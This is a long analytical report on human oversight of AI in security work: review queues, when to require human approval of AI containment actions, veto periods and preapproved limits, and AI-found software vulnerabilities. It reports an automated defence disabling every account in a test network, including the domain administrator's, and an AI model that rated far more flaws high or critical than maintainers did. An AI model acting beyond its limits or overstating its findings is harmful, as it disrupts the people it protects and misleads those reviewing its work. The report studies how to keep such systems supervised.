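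None of the SOC studies described here varied the attack rate to measure its effect on the share of attacks that analysts caught. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited and from the AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages*, which missed more errors when told to expect few.

Planting attacks among the cleared alerts would make review less monotonous as well as measure how many attacks reviewers catch. Adding ten to every 476 cleared alerts would raise the rate of attacks to about one in 44 alerts. But the SOC would then be measuring the catch rate with attacks more common than usual, and that rate might fall if the planting stopped. Varying the number of planted attacks, and the hour of the shift at which they appear, would help distinguish misses caused by the rarity of attacks from those caused by tiredness.

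### What the 2026 surveys measured

In May 2026, the certification body ISC2 surveyed 856 cybersecurity professionals who use AI at work. *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports that 63% said the time they spent reviewing or validating AI outputs had increased over the past year, and 65% said the same about deciding when to trust or act on those outputs.

These answers show whether time went up or down, but not by how much. Someone who went from five minutes a day to ten counts the same as someone who went from one hour to four. People who used more AI than a year earlier would spend more time checking it, even if each check got quicker, and 48% said they spent less time on work without AI. For hands-on work, 35% reported less, 32% more and 33% no change. The respondents also worked across cybersecurity, not only in SOCs.

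More time spent validating AI output seems to go along with more stress. Among people who said AI had increased their stress, 74% spent more time validating its output, compared with 57% of those who said it had reduced their stress. The survey can't establish which caused which. Overall, more people reported a decrease in stress (48%) than an increase (32%).

ISC2 also states that 89% of respondents had experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes. That figure is probably too high. It comes from a question about who is held accountable, and ISC2 counted everyone except those who said they had not yet encountered such a recommendation. Some of the people counted may have been describing their employer's policy rather than their own experience.

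*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 security and IT professionals whose organisations were using AI or planning to. About a tenth were SOC analysts. Of those surveyed, 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Use of AI in security also rose over that period, from 50% to 78%, so more people had the chance to see it fail. About two-thirds said AI had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, including 9% who said it had done so more than 20 times. Nobody can turn these answers into an error rate without knowing how often the teams used AI.

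Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, and the security company Backslash was among the sponsors. Neither has an obvious interest in exaggerating AI's failures. The more troubling result is that 45% tracked time and cost savings but only 25% tracked recall, so many teams would know that AI had shortened their queue but not how many attacks it had dismissed.

SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for assessing SOC maturity, asked about 200 SOCs what value they got from AI. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 10% said excellent, 19% said good, and 71% said some or none. The 71% figure may make the result sound worse than it is, because it includes SOCs that got some value. The answers are opinions, although the article calls the survey an objective benchmark. Conifers, which contributed the article, blames the poor results on disconnected tools and sells a product meant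 to solve that problem. On SOC-CMM's forum, *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* cautions that the report's comparisons with the previous year are still "relatively short term".

Other vendors' surveys sound far more positive. In a poll of 500 security professionals that Rapid7 commissioned, 98% said AI reduces alert fatigue (*AI is Working in the SOC*, 2026). *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a poll of 500 by the automation company Swimlane, in which 47% named greater capacity as one of AI's two biggest effects. This doesn't contradict ISC2, because people can spend more time checking AI and still get through more work. Of Swimlane's respondents, 92% were also confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but in Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had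 wrongly cleared.

Vendors' figures for the remaining workload are also hard to interpret. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a report by the network security company ExtraHop in which analysts spend 68% of their day on reactive triage and manual data gathering. Dropzone AI's survey, reported by Kelly, found that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated. Respondents can only guess at that share unless their SOC records it, and both companies sell products meant to reduce the work.

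Results from studies that timed people differ from ISC2's. Editing an AI summary at Google took no longer than writing one, and the university researchers triaged tickets faster with their agent. These measurements cover single tasks and leave out the repairs that Bartolucci and Vivo worry about. A SOC could measure the whole workload from its own ticket timestamps. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) did this for software flaws and found that a team of roughly constant size went from closing about 33 a day to about 14. Many SOCs report a less useful metric, the number of incidents handled, which shows how busy a team is but not how long anything waited. It was the most common metric in Crowley's survey for the tenth year running.

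### Shortening the queue

The overloaded team in the first example receives 66 cases an hour and clears 60. It could bring the average down to ten minutes in several ways, each with different risks.

Removing 12 alerts an hour at the source would be enough, if they take as long to review as the others. The safest alerts to remove are those with a known harmless cause, such as the nightly backups mentioned earlier. Exempting only the backup server during the backup hour loses little coverage, but switching off the whole rule would also hide real data theft.

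Grouping related alerts would stop the backlog growing if it turned the 66 alerts into 44 cases that each took 20% longer to review. If each took 50% longer, the team could clear only 40 cases an hour and the backlog would keep growing. Grouping can also improve decisions, because an analyst who sees the foreign login and the forwarding rule together is more likely to recognise the attack. But a wrong dismissal closes every alert in the group.

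Specialist queues add no capacity by themselves and can make waiting worse. Suppose the team received 54 cases an hour and split into two halves, each receiving 27 and clearing 30. The average time would double from ten minutes to 20, because one half could be idle while cases piled up for the other. The specialists would have to work 10% faster to get back to ten minutes. Splitting makes more sense when specialists catch more errors, or when it keeps two-minute checks from being stuck behind two-hour investigations. Letting idle specialists help the other queue avoids much of the extra delay.

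Hiring helps most when a team is nearly at capacity. With 59 arrivals an hour, 10% more capacity would cut the average time from an hour to under nine minutes. The overloaded team would need 20% more capacity. The security leaders in Crowley's survey said that staffing, including headcount limits and hiring freezes, limited their spending on priorities more than anything else. A reserve of trained staff who can join for a few hours, like the Army laboratory's, may be easier to get than permanent posts.

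Reviewing less requires no upfront investment, and it tends to happen whether or not anyone plans it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a queue is congested, a reviewer who wants to save time overall will let more of the AI's doubtful outputs through unchecked. A SOC does better to decide in advance which checks to drop, starting with those that prevent the least loss.

That calculation should include the delay each check imposes on other cases. When 54 cases arrive each hour, adding one more per hour raises the average time from ten minutes to 12, so the other 54 wait a combined 108 minutes longer. When 58 arrive, adding one more raises the average from 30 minutes to 60, and the other 58 wait a combined 29 hours longer. If 1% of cases are attacks that each do $1 of damage per minute, the extra delay costs about $1 in the first situation and $17 in the second. A check worth $5 by the earlier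 formula is worth making at 54 arrivals but not at 58. Saving such checks for when no urgent case is waiting avoids most of the delay, but a team that is always behind may never get to them.

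## Human approval of containment and other response actions

An AI can be right about a threat and still choose the wrong response, as GPT-5.2 often did in the OpenSec tests, so the approver has to check the proposed action as well as the verdict. This means weighing what the action would disrupt against what the intruder could do while it awaits approval.

### What a wrong action costs

The cost of a mistake depends on how many people lose service, for how long, and what remains broken after someone reverses the action.

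| Action | Who loses service if it is wrong | How to undo it | What undoing it does not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Usually few people, but many if the address belongs to a shared cloud service | Delete the block | Messages and orders that failed |
| Disable an account | One employee, or every automated job that uses the account | Re-enable the account | Missed deadlines, failed jobs |
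| Isolate a laptop | One employee | Release it remotely | Lost working time |
| Isolate a central server | Everyone who depends on it | Reconnect it and restart dependent systems | Lost sales, interrupted transactions |

An action that is reversible in principle may be hard to reverse in practice. trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's guide to a Microsoft product, notes that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may lose contact with the security service once isolated, so a remote command to release it might never arrive. Disabling administrators' accounts can lock out the people who would undo the mistake. Other actions have no undo function. Microsoft warns that analysts can't undo actions taken through Live Response, its tool for running commands on a remote device.

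### When prior approval pays

Let p be the probability that the threat is real and C the cost of a wrong action. If an approver stops a share d of wrong actions, approval saves (1 − p)dC on average. But when the threat is real, waiting raises the chance of a loss L by h, at an average cost of phL. Before counting the approver's time and wrong refusals, approval pays when

(1 − p)dC > phL

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the approver stops 80% of wrong actions, and delaying a correct action adds five percentage points to the chance of a $200,000 loss. The expected cost of waiting for approval is 0.95 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $9,500. If a wrong action costs $5,000, approval saves only 0.05 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $200, so the SOC should act without waiting. If a wrong action costs $2 million, approval saves $80,000, so the SOC should wait. The break-even point is a wrong action that costs $237,500.

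That break-even cost is sensitive to the AI's reliability and to how critically the approver reads its requests.

| Chance that the threat is real | Approver stops 80% of wrong actions | Approver stops 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% | $237,500 | $950,000 |
| 99% | $1.24 million | $4.95 million |

Ten minutes of the approver's time costs about $12 at the earlier labour rate, which is negligible at this scale, but wrong refusals can be expensive. If the approver refuses 2% of justified actions, and each refusal raises the chance of loss by 50 percentage points, approval costs another $1,900 per request.

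A system's importance alone doesn't determine whether it needs approval, because L and C are usually both higher for important systems. If an attack on the central server would cost $10 million, the delay costs $475,000, while approval saves only $80,000.

The formula also counts disruption only for false alarms, although an outage costs about the same during a real attack. If the $2 million is mostly the cost of an outage, isolating the server to prevent a $200,000 loss is a mistake even when the attack is real. An approver who knows this can choose a smaller action, such as blocking one type of traffic. The formula omits this benefit, which does not shrink as the AI's verdicts improve.

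### How fast intruders move and people respond

The value of h depends on how quickly the approver acts compared with the intruder. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines "breakout time" as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. It puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It also says that intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. Intruders can do some damage without reaching a second system. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry.

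An approver may have less time than the 29-minute average. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution, 29% of intruders who had not yet moved would do so within the next ten minutes, and 87% within the next hour. If one in five of those moves led to the loss, a ten-minute approval would give an h of about 6%, close to the figure in the example. An hour's wait would raise h to 17% and the cost of delay from $9,500 to about $33,000.

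Attacks run by AI may shorten these times. An analysis by the SANS Institute estimates that AI gains higher privileges and moves between systems about 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. But in an incident described on the same page, four days passed between the attacking agent's first reconnaissance and its full attack, so faster individual steps don't always leave defenders without time to respond.

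Figures on how quickly people approve response actions are much scarcer than figures on how quickly attackers move. Security operations centers (SOCs) publish target and total response times, which combine waiting for an analyst, investigating and deciding, and rarely show how long the approval took. A SOC can measure this by logging when the AI requests approval, when a person first opens the request, and when that person answers.

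### Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender, a widely used suite of security software, already contains some attacks without human approval. Its automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from devices, accounts, email and other services into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls and acts to contain it. According to Microsoft, it can disable a user's account, restrict what a suspect account can do on protected devices, or make other devices block traffic from a compromised one. A preview feature available since May 2026 can also cut a compromised device off from the network directly.

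Microsoft says it maintains at least 99% confidence for containment actions, defined as the precision of its detectors on production data. It runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually. The 99% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses, and a customer with unusual but legitimate activity could see lower precision than average. Microsoft decides which detections were correct using both machine learning outputs and expert classification, so its measurement is not fully independent of the technology it is measuring.

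For a single laptop, the feature does not need to be that precise. With the example's other figures unchanged, human approval saves money only if a wrong isolation costs more than $1.24 million at 99% precision, or more than $50,000 at 80%.

Microsoft Defender fully isolates only employees' workstations. On machines such as domain controllers, which manage logins for a whole network, it blocks particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves essential functions running, according to trackr.live. Administrators can also exempt accounts and network addresses, or switch off automated response for a group of devices, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Microsoft advises against exemptions because they leave an attacker free to use whatever is exempt. A SOC that exempts a machine therefore needs someone on call who can contain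 it by hand.

Analysts can release an isolated device or re-enable an account from the incident page. Isolation also ends automatically after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft tells analysts to finish investigating before reversing a response action, because an attacker could resume work on a device released too early.

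Microsoft showcases an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which it reports that Defender isolated the affected computer 128 seconds after the first detection. Defender took 102 of those seconds to reach a decision, so an intruder as fast as the one in CrowdStrike's 27-second case would have outpaced the automated system too. The 128 seconds also exclude the time before detection. One part of Microsoft's timeline has the user opening the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first detection came at 09:23. Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials, which is plausible but impossible to confirm from one case.

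Microsoft has not published an overall rate of wrong containments, according to trackr.live. The most worrying public evidence is in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper published by the SANS Institute. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that when Enriquez simulated an attacker in a test network of 18 accounts, Microsoft Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and made the domain inaccessible.

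The test network was too small to show how often that would happen in a large company, but the result exposes a gap in the 99% requirement. Defender was responding to real hostile activity, so a precision figure could count its detections as correct even though the response shut everyone out. Enriquez calls for safeguards that factor in an account's privileges. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers can tune the feature, exclude assets and reverse its actions.

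Enriquez also describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Defender automatically disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts mistook these changes for the attacker spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. The containment worked, but people can supervise an automated system only if they can tell its actions from an attacker's. Defender's incident page now marks such cases with a tag and a yellow banner.

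### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

On 2 February 2026, one wrong label on a harmless file set off alerts for customers of the security company SentinelOne in several regions. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) attributes the error to an outside supplier's reputation feed, a list of files known to be good or bad. Some customers who had switched on automatic enforcement also had machines quarantined from the network. SentinelOne declared the incident resolved about four hours after its first posted update but did not say how many machines lost their connection.

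A similar failure locked people out of Microsoft accounts in April 2025. Microsoft traced it to login tokens that it had recorded by mistake, and SOCRadar reports that invalidating the tokens triggered alerts and lockouts for a small percentage of users over five hours. Administrators grew suspicious because the affected accounts had passwords that were not used elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

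Neither failure began with an AI agent's reasoning, but an agent that trusts a faulty feed could spread the feed's errors just as widely. Requiring approval for each action might not have helped much, because an approver looking at one request would have seen a file labeled malicious or a password reported as leaked, and would probably have agreed. The mistake was easier to see when the same file or the same kind of alert appeared on many machines at once.

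Delay did far more damage at Capita, a British outsourcing company. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file on 22 March 2023. A high-priority alert followed within ten minutes, and some automated action was immediate, but Capita took 58 hours to quarantine the computer, although its target response time was one hour. The intruder had a domain administrator's account within four hours of the download, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so quarantining the first computer on the third day was far too late. On 29 and 30 March, the attacker stole nearly a terabyte of data, affecting 6.6 million people, and then deployed ransomware.

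The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Capita £14 million, reduced from a provisional £45 million. Part of the penalty was for weak controls on administrator accounts, so the delay does not account for all of the harm. Capita's SOC was understaffed, not waiting for a manager's approval, and the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) records that Capita had been missing its response targets since at least September 2022. In a SOC like that, requiring approval for containment can mean that nothing is contained at night or at busy times.

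### The case against approving every action

By 2026, several security leaders at large companies were arguing that people should stop approving each step an agent takes. At the RSAC security conference in March, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, called human approval "just too slow" for many defences against AI-run attacks (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, added that reviewing everything won't scale and leaves people with the boring work of ticking off actions. That fits Bainbridge's evidence that people are poor at monitoring machines that are nearly always right.

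DeSousa said breakout times had fallen to under 30 seconds, which is close to CrowdStrike's fastest case rather than its average. A policy designed only for the fastest attacks would remove approval in many cases where there is time for it. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, made the narrower claim that PayPal removes the human where it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. If p were 100%, an approver would have no wrong verdicts to stop. But SentinelOne's systems treated a harmless file as known to be bad, so a SOC should check such certainty against past outcomes.

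Supporters of human approval argue that speed is only one part of a good decision. Writing about AI-generated software fixes, the research firm ISG warns that AI may recommend changes without understanding which operations depend on the system, and calls for testing, approval, rollback plans and accountability. Security leaders quoted in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) want each agent to have its own identity, permissions limited to its task, an audit trail, and human oversight of high-risk actions. The analyst Jon Oltsik told SiliconANGLE that companies must be more careful about where in the process they involve people, but that people are still needed to make decisions.

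Few people want a manager to approve the quarantine of every infected laptop, so the disagreement is over actions that could stop a business from operating. A human reviewer adds context to these decisions only if they know the business, and an analyst at an outside monitoring company may know no more than the AI about tonight's payroll run. The business can also record some of that knowledge in advance, as a list of accounts and servers that the AI must not touch, although such lists go out of date.

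Requiring a person to approve each action does not necessarily improve accountability. ISACA, a professional association, describes an emerging model in which an agent must wait for a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation. The signature proves who approved the action, but not that they understood it or had time to refuse. A manager who spends a week deciding an agent's limits can answer for the results at least as well as an analyst who approves a request in ten seconds.

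### Four ways to divide the decision

A SOC has more choices than approving everything or nothing.

| Arrangement | Delay to a justified action | How people limit mistakes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Until someone answers | They refuse wrong actions | Nobody may be available |
| Veto period | A fixed few minutes | They cancel the action before it starts | Silence counts as consent |
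| Preapproved limits | None within the limits | They decide beforehand what the AI may do | The limits may not fit a new attack |
| Review after a reversible action | None | They undo wrong actions quickly | Some harm has already happened |

A veto period suits actions that are moderately expensive to get wrong. Suppose the AI announces an action and carries it out two minutes later unless someone objects. Analysts have time to stop only 30% of wrong actions, but the wait adds just one percentage point to the chance of loss, which costs $1,900 with the other figures from the example. A veto period is then cheaper than either acting at once or waiting for full approval when a wrong action costs between about $127,000 and $304,000. Below that range the SOC should act at once, and above it the SOC should wait for approval. If nobody is watching at 02:14, the veto period only delays the action.

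For most laptops and ordinary accounts, reviewing an action afterwards protects against mistakes nearly as well as requiring approval first. Suppose 5% of laptop isolations are mistaken, and each mistake would cost $500 an hour for ten hours, or $5,000. If someone reviews every isolation within an hour and recognises 80% of the mistakes, review saves an average of $180 per isolation. Prior approval would save $200, but the delay would cost $9,500. The $180 saving depends on completing the review within the hour, so these cases should go ahead of routine audits in the queue.

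Preapproved limits are the best protection against one mistake repeated many times. The formula doesn't account for this risk because it treats each action separately. If a bad label matched 500 laptops, isolating all of them for ten hours would cost $2.5 million. A limit of five isolations an hour would hold the cost to $25,000 before a person had to decide whether to continue. A second limit could prevent the AI from ever disabling the last working administrator account, which would have kept Enriquez's test network accessible. The business should help set these limits because, as trackr.live argues, a SOC can't decide alone which machines are too important for the company to lose.

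Attackers can exploit limits too. An intruder who knew about the cap could provoke five needless isolations and then attack a sixth machine, much as the simulated attacker in Shah and colleagues' study used up the Army laboratory's reserve. A real ransomware outbreak could also exceed the cap within minutes. When the cap is reached, the system should urgently alert a person and show the whole pattern on one screen, instead of quietly stopping containment.

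These arrangements work best together. In the 02:14 case, the AI could end the foreign session, require a new password and suspend the forwarding rule at once, because an analyst can reverse all three if the employee turns out to be travelling. The AI could disable the account after a veto period, or only with approval if the account runs payroll. Isolating the mail server would need approval from someone who knows what else depends on it.

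All of this assumes that people can stop the system when it goes wrong. In an early release of a 2026 ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour. The question covered AI systems in general, not just those in SOCs. A SOC can test its own speed by having the AI isolate a spare laptop and disable a test account at night, then timing how long the staff on duty take to notice and restore them.

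## Checking software vulnerabilities found by AI

Checking a suspected software flaw is usually less urgent than containing an intruder, but AI now finds suspected flaws much faster than people can confirm and repair them. Many are in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Reports of these flaws go to the software's maintainers, who decide what changes go into it and are often unpaid.

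### From suspected flaw to released fix

Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a serious flaw in curl, a tool that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet. The flaw went through every stage in a month. Tong reported it on 15 September 2026, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, has described what followed.

A scanner first produces a candidate vulnerability, such as a crash or a theory about how the code could fail. An expert then tries to trigger the fault with a small test, called a reproducer. They also check that the fault occurs in the current version and that the documentation doesn't already warn about the behaviour. In one case, Tong supplied a complete test environment, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

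To rate severity, an expert works out what an attacker would need and what they could gain. Here, curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, so a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and make curl run it as code. But the victim had to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to that server, and the attack depended on a memory layout that differs between systems. The team thought a crash was much more likely than a takeover and rated the flaw high rather than critical.

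The finder reports a serious flaw privately so that attackers don't learn of it first. Before sending the report, they should check which version introduced the flaw and whether the maintainers already know about it. Stenberg also wants the finder to open the report with a few sentences in their own words, because someone who can't write them doesn't yet understand the flaw.

When maintainers fix a vulnerability, they check that the patch removes the cause and not just the symptom the test revealed, and they look for the same mistake elsewhere. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces fixes, researchers immediately use AI to search for gaps in them.

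The last decision is when to release the fix. The team cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six, but no further, to avoid introducing new mistakes. The fix came out on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities, and protects only the users who install it.

### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest Claude models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) tracks what has happened to the findings in open-source software. The table shows the counts for 2 November.

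| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic has hired six firms to reproduce the findings, rate them and write the reports. The firms have confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which is good evidence that the models usually find real faults. But they have reviewed only about one finding in six, and Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious, so the share of real faults among the other 31,590 may be higher or lower.

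The 94.2% is also a weak measure of whether findings are useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although a slow one.

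Anthropic describes human triage as the rate-limiting step. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it says about 6,000 reviews took six months. At that pace, reviewing the remaining candidates would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. Triage is not the only limit, because the firms have confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic has reported after review. Some are already known to maintainers, but Anthropic says many others are waiting because of limited capacity.

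Of the reports that maintainers have received, 3,225 (63%) did not go through the outside review and, according to the dashboard, may contain false positives. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and in October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends them to any eligible project that signs up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Those projects may benefit more from getting an unreviewed report now than from waiting until next year for a reviewed one.

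Maintainers have patched more vulnerabilities, but new reports have outnumbered the patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported findings as of 22 May. By November, the share patched had risen from 6% to 12%, while the number without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to 4,458. Some of those findings will never need a patch, but the pattern resembles the overloaded queue described earlier.

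### VulnCheck's criticisms

Garrity (2026) examined the dashboard in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings then showed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity argued that this cast doubt on the share of findings the firms had confirmed, then 91.4%.

Withdrawn entries and a low number of fixes are weak evidence that the reported flaws weren't real. Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the finding repeats a known issue, or when an edit to its details creates a new entry. Maintainers may have fixed few flaws because they are busy.

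Garrity's complaint about inconsistent totals is stronger. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202. Delay may account for part of that gap, because Anthropic names a finding only after a waiting period. It explains less convincingly why one of Anthropic's lists had 70 entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and another had 82. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is a direct downside of letting findings wait.

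In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, so the ledger is a poor measure of how quickly vulnerabilities are fixed.

The number of duplicates on the ledger rose from two to 1,670. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it matches another of its own, although VulnCheck interprets the increase as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits. Anthropic says it had already reported many of these duplicates, and it lowered its November totals after discovering the mistake. It therefore sent some maintainers the same bug more than once, which more thorough checking before submission would have prevented.

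### From invented reports to credible ones

The curl project has received both false and accurate AI reports. In December 2024, it was getting about two vulnerability reports a week. Stenberg (2024), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*, counted about 7% as AI inventions, and roughly the same share were real vulnerabilities. Invented reports became a much heavier burden in 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up crash record.

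On 1 February 2026, the project ended its bug bounty, which had paid people who found real flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had almost disappeared by spring. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI was also getting better at finding flaws. Anthropic says that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

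Better vulnerability reports did not reduce the curl team's work. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to around March. By October, the team had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all involving AI to some degree. A reviewer can reject an invented report as soon as they find that the function it describes does not exist. A credible report takes hours or days to check, because the team has to understand an unusual sequence of events and decide whether it could hurt anyone. AI-written reports are also repetitive and run to hundreds of lines.

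The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August so that its members could rest. It had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, so ignoring AI reports would have left users exposed to real flaws.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those running projects with more than 50 contributors named burnout as their top concern about AI-assisted work. They estimated that nearly a third of proposed code changes were low quality or AI-generated. This estimate doesn't separate careful AI-assisted work from low-quality work, and it covers code changes, not vulnerability reports.

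### Is it real, and does it matter?

On 5 November, OSS Scanner sent the curl team 45 claimed vulnerabilities that no outside firm had reviewed. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, but only five of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities. An expert who checked only whether each problem existed would have removed four reports, and also judging whether it threatened users would have led them to reclassify another 36. By the reasoning of the earlier value formula, the second check is worth more here because it changes far more decisions.

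Those 36 reports were still useful because the team also wants to fix ordinary bugs. However, a confirmed vulnerability needs a CVE entry and a security advisory, and organisations that use curl then have to respond to it. A finder who labelled the bugs correctly would spare everyone that work without hiding anything from the maintainers.

Checking that a flaw exists still matters. The fix proposed in the one completely wrong report would have replaced safe code with code that had the reported vulnerability. Accuracy also varies between scans. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) covers a scan in May with Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest type of model. According to Garrity's summary, three of the scan's five claims were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

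A clean scan does not prove that a program is safe, either. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE then submitted 29 findings, six of which became CVEs. Three weeks later, Anthropic's scanner found the serious flaw described above.

The dashboard data also suggest that Claude is weak at rating severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have lowered at least 44% of Claude's high and critical ratings. Anthropic's preference for serious findings can't explain the gap, because both figures describe the same flaws.

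Maintainers know how people use their software, which makes them the best judges of whether an attack is realistic. But they are not neutral, since a lower rating means less urgent work. Stenberg says curl has raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, partly because it receives so many reports. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs, so its remaining flaws may be less serious than those in a neglected project.

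Records of actual attacks provide another, imperfect test. VulnCheck tracked 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The others may have been minor, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, which is the purpose of finding them.

The outside firms' ratings could help settle the question. If the firms usually agree with maintainers, they are correcting Claude's ratings before the reports go out, but if they usually agree with Claude, they may be deferring to it, as analysts did in Microsoft's phishing trial. Anthropic could test for deference by hiding Claude's rating from the firms on a random half of the findings.

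### Checking before submission

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft have tried doing more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that used MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several AI models to search for vulnerabilities. The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

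商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial in which a Microsoft model scanned open-source code and GitHub's security team removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed that each problem was real and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project, or about an hour per report if that means two days of one person's time.

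This moved a lot of work away from maintainers. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour. At 30 minutes each, even 2,000 raw findings would have taken maintainers 1,000 hours, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 reports. Removing duplicates also lowers the count, so the fall from thousands to 99 is not a false-positive rate.

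By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws but had released only 14 of the fixes. The ImageMagick maintainer said the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and the hard part was fixing them in the limited time maintainers have.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the checking contributed. All six projects already had support from a GitHub security fund, and no similar group of projects received unchecked reports. The 56% fix rate also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 12%, which covers 680 projects and reports of different ages.

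Without such checking, the recipient bears the cost of reviewing the findings. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security, a security vendor, in which scanning one company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them cost about $128,000 in labour, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. A finder who pays only for the scan has little reason to limit how many findings they send.

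### What makes a report easier to handle

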